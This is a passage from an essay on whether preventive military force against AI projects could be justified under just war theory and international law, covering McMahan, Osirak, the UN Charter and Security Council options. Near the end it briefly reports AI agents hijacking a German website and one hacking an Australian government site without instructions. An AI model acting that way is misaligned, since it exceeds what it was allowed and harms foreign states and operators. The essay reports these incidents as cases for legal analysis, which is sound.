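The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks theories like Walzer's are too strict. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, he argues that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. On this view, an attack's imminence matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming.

He imagines someone who will be paralysed in a week and has discovered an enemy's detailed plan to kill them then. The police refuse to help, and there is nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the victim may kill first, since waiting would be fatal. Many people would accept preventive war in similar conditions:

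- there is compelling evidence of a future unjust attack;
- defence is possible now but would be impossible, or much harder, later;
- peaceful means have failed or would fail.

Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, also puts less weight on timing and would distinguish preemptive from preventive wars by how certain the wrong is. People who expect superintelligence to overwhelm every defence can use this reasoning. They think the second condition will soon hold for the whole world.

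McMahan nevertheless concludes that preventive war is very rarely justifiable in practice. A murderer's diary may be good evidence of what one person will do, but a government contains many people with conflicting aims, and forecasts of government action are often wrong. A preventive war would also kill soldiers who knew nothing of their leaders' plans. The victims of a strike on a data centre would mostly be technicians, guards and builders. A researcher who knowingly worked on a forbidden system might share some responsibility for the danger, but an electrician would have very little.

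He finds the case for preventive action stronger when the target has already committed a wrong that makes it more likely to attack later. If Iraq had possessed illegal weapons in 2003, he argues, it would have broken its ceasefire terms and endangered others, which might have made it liable to preventive action. A country that joined a pause agreement and then secretly trained a banned system would be in a similar position. A country that never joined would have broken no promise, so an attacker would have to argue that endangering everyone is a serious enough wrong by itself.

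McMahan considers Israel's raid on Osirak illegal but thinks there is a strong case that it was legitimate prevention, partly because, by his account, it caused no casualties. It killed eleven people, and Iraq's weapons programme was probably less advanced than Israel feared. If a careful philosopher can be wrong about his best example more than twenty years after the raid, a cabinet with a few weeks to decide could easily make worse mistakes.

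### If every state could claim the right

Anyone who defends a preventive attack also has to accept that an enemy may act on the same rule. McMahan notes that the Bush administration justified the 2003 war by citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, recent aggression and hostile language. Critics replied that all three charges also applied to the United States. Most people believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are not, so governments would regularly misuse even a well-written rule.

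The fear of falling behind in AI is a poor justification for force, because it would give China at least as good a claim to bomb American data centres. The fear of losing control is a better one. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence can accept a rule that applies to their own country too, as long as their country has stopped trying to build it. Other governments could still cite the same fear to justify attacking a commercial rival.

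The attacks on Iran show how readily leaders stretch the category of permitted force. Fiala observes in *Thinking Critically about the Iran War* that President Trump first said in 2026 that he was eliminating "imminent threats", then moved towards reasons that scholars would call preventive. Reichberg and Syse (2025) had already judged in *Preventive war is wrong* that the previous year's attacks failed an important moral test, drawing on the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who saw fear of being wronged as a powerful incentive to do wrong. First Things' *Just War Theory and Epic Fury* is more sympathetic to Trump. It treats last resort as a matter of practical judgement, since leaders can always keep talking in theory, and gives them some benefit of the doubt.

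### Whether a small chance of extinction is enough

Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so his argument doesn't rely on a small probability. Most of the officials he would need to persuade probably think extinction is much less likely. They could still reach his conclusion about the use of force, because even a small probability of losing everyone on Earth is an enormous expected loss.

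That calculation would justify force too easily. A government could use it to defend attacking any foreign laboratory whose work somebody had imagined causing human extinction, including one that studied viruses. Floyd guards against this by requiring a sufficiently high probability, and McMahan by requiring strong evidence before a state kills people who have done nothing wrong. Neither gives a figure, but both would reject the idea that a large enough disaster makes the probability irrelevant.

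A government that takes small chances of catastrophe seriously also has to consider those created by using force, including the risk that bombing a nuclear power starts a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. And a strike that only delayed AI development might do little to reduce the chance of extinction.

Disagreement among experts makes the figures even harder to use. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. More than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and they depend on contested assumptions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a literature review, examines those assumptions.

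How a government combines such judgements can decide the outcome. Suppose one of ten experts puts the chance at 50 per cent and the other nine at 0.1 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, almost all of it due to one expert, while the median is 0.1 per cent. A president could get a figure about fifty times higher from the same advisers if the staff used the average instead of the median.

The disagreement weakens the case for milder steps much less. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because the premium is affordable. Inspections, incident reports and a cap that also binds the country proposing it can be worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk, and governments can reverse them if the fear proves groundless. Because a strike is irreversible, governments would need strong evidence that a particular project was about to cause a disaster, rather than a general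 estimate of the danger from AI, to justify one.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use of force itself would be unlawful. Some versions of MAIM would require a country to warn publicly that it will bomb a rival's data centre. That warning would therefore be illegal unless the bombing would be legal.

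Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally. Others accept an older right to act just before an attack, and cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Walzer's "sufficient threat" standard is deliberately looser.

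McMahan calls the illegality of preventive war uncontroversial. A panel advising the United Nations reached much the same view in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

A training run is not an armed attack, and months before it finishes nobody could call an attack imminent. Some lawyers would let a state act at its last opportunity to defend itself, but they assume that an enemy has decided to attack. The law of self-defence was not written for accidents, such as a system escaping control. States can sometimes plead necessity when they break a rule to avert a disaster. Britain bombed the wreck of an oil tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, off Cornwall in 1967 to limit pollution,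 and nobody seriously objected. But the plea does not excuse aggression against another state.

An attacker would also have to obey the laws of war, and a strike on a civilian training run could seldom comply with them. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), an analysis of Iran's strikes on Amazon, says that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before striking. A prediction about what an unfinished model might do would not meet that requirement.

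### From Osirak to the strikes on Iran

Twelve days after the Osirak raid, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, affirmed Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The Council imposed no sanctions.

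The resolution is the closest the Council has come to ruling on an attack like the one some strategists contemplate for AI. Israel had claimed self-defence against a technology with both civilian and military uses, and Council members, including rivals Washington and Moscow, rejected the claim. In a comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader made the same point about Yudkowsky's plan, saying that Israel had made the right decision but that an unlawful raid could not serve as a legal precedent.

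Opinion was more divided when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The legal journal *JUSTICE* cites an essay whose title calls the attack "fully justified under international law". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive and Preventive Wars* described the strikes as powerful states evading the law under the guise of self-defence. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* raised in its title the possibility that Israel and Iran were already at war, in which case Israel might not have needed a new justification for each attack. That argument would not help the United States or China, which are at peace with each other.

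The Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so. In March 2026, after the next round of attacks, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) examined American compliance with legal rules that were already weakening. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accuses the administration of no longer pretending to comply. Earlier American governments stretched the law but still offered legal arguments. Abandoning those arguments makes it harder to achieve the predictable state use of force that Yudkowsky wants.

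### The Security Council and consent in advance

The UN Security Council can authorise force without waiting for an attack. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may decide that a situation threatens the peace, then impose sanctions or approve military action. Nothing in the Charter would prevent it from treating a superintelligence project as such a threat. The Council has used Chapter VII to regulate technology before. In 2004 it declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace and ordered every state to pass laws keeping such weapons from terrorists.

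Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a decision to authorise force. The Council could therefore approve action against a small country with no powerful allies, but not against the United States, China or Russia. Strikes on those three would be the most likely to start a catastrophic war, so the veto may do some good.

Under MIRI's drafts, members would accept enforcement when they join, which is meant to avoid the problem. Article XII of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website says that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions" in self-defence. The website offers the text as an illustration and acknowledges that it was not written by experts in international law.

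States can consent to foreign forces on their territory, and some have done so in advance. African Union members agreed that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, though it has never sent troops under that clause. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action to protect the constitution of Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Cyprus denies that the treaty permitted force, and Turkish troops are still there.

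Lawyers disagree about whether a state's advance consent to the use of force still counts if its government objects when the soldiers arrive. The UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and a treaty that permitted aggression would be void. Advance consent would be safest if it covered specific acts, such as letting an international team switch off a cluster, rather than air strikes based on any member's evidence. It could not bind a country that had not signed the treaty.

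The Council could also endorse a pause agreement at the start and approve automatic penalties for a proven breach. It did something similar with UN sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Authorising force automatically would require the permanent members to give up their veto in advance, and none has signalled that it would.

### What lawyers have said about AI since September 2026

The company leaders' warnings and the break-ins of 2026 drew new attention to AI from international lawyers. On 16 September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

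In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2 October 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses two questions about sovereignty, including whether a country gains more legal protection for its data centres by classing them as critical infrastructure, as Britain did in 2024. If it does, sabotaging them could be a more serious breach of the law even without armed force, which would affect the covert steps in MAIM.

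AI systems can interfere with foreign countries by accident. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026, and news emerged in September that one had hacked an Australian government site without instructions. Van Benthem also asks whether a state would violate another's sovereignty if its defensive AI mounted an operation that nobody had ordered. That depends partly on whether a violation requires intent, which is unsettled. A state that mistook such an accident for a deliberate attack might respond with force.

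Later in October, Future of Citizenship asked in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Some states already claim a right to attack terrorists in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, and a government might extend that claim to an AI system running on foreign servers. The extension would be legally weak, because many states reject the doctrine and those that accept it apply it to groups of people who have carried out or planned armed attacks.

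In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) finds a similar gap in the law on weapons, which governs human decisions and is poorly suited to machines that select their own targets. He wrote on 13 November, days before governments were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The following week, Martin and Kelly proposed auditable limits on AI development, which governments could adopt without changing the law on force.
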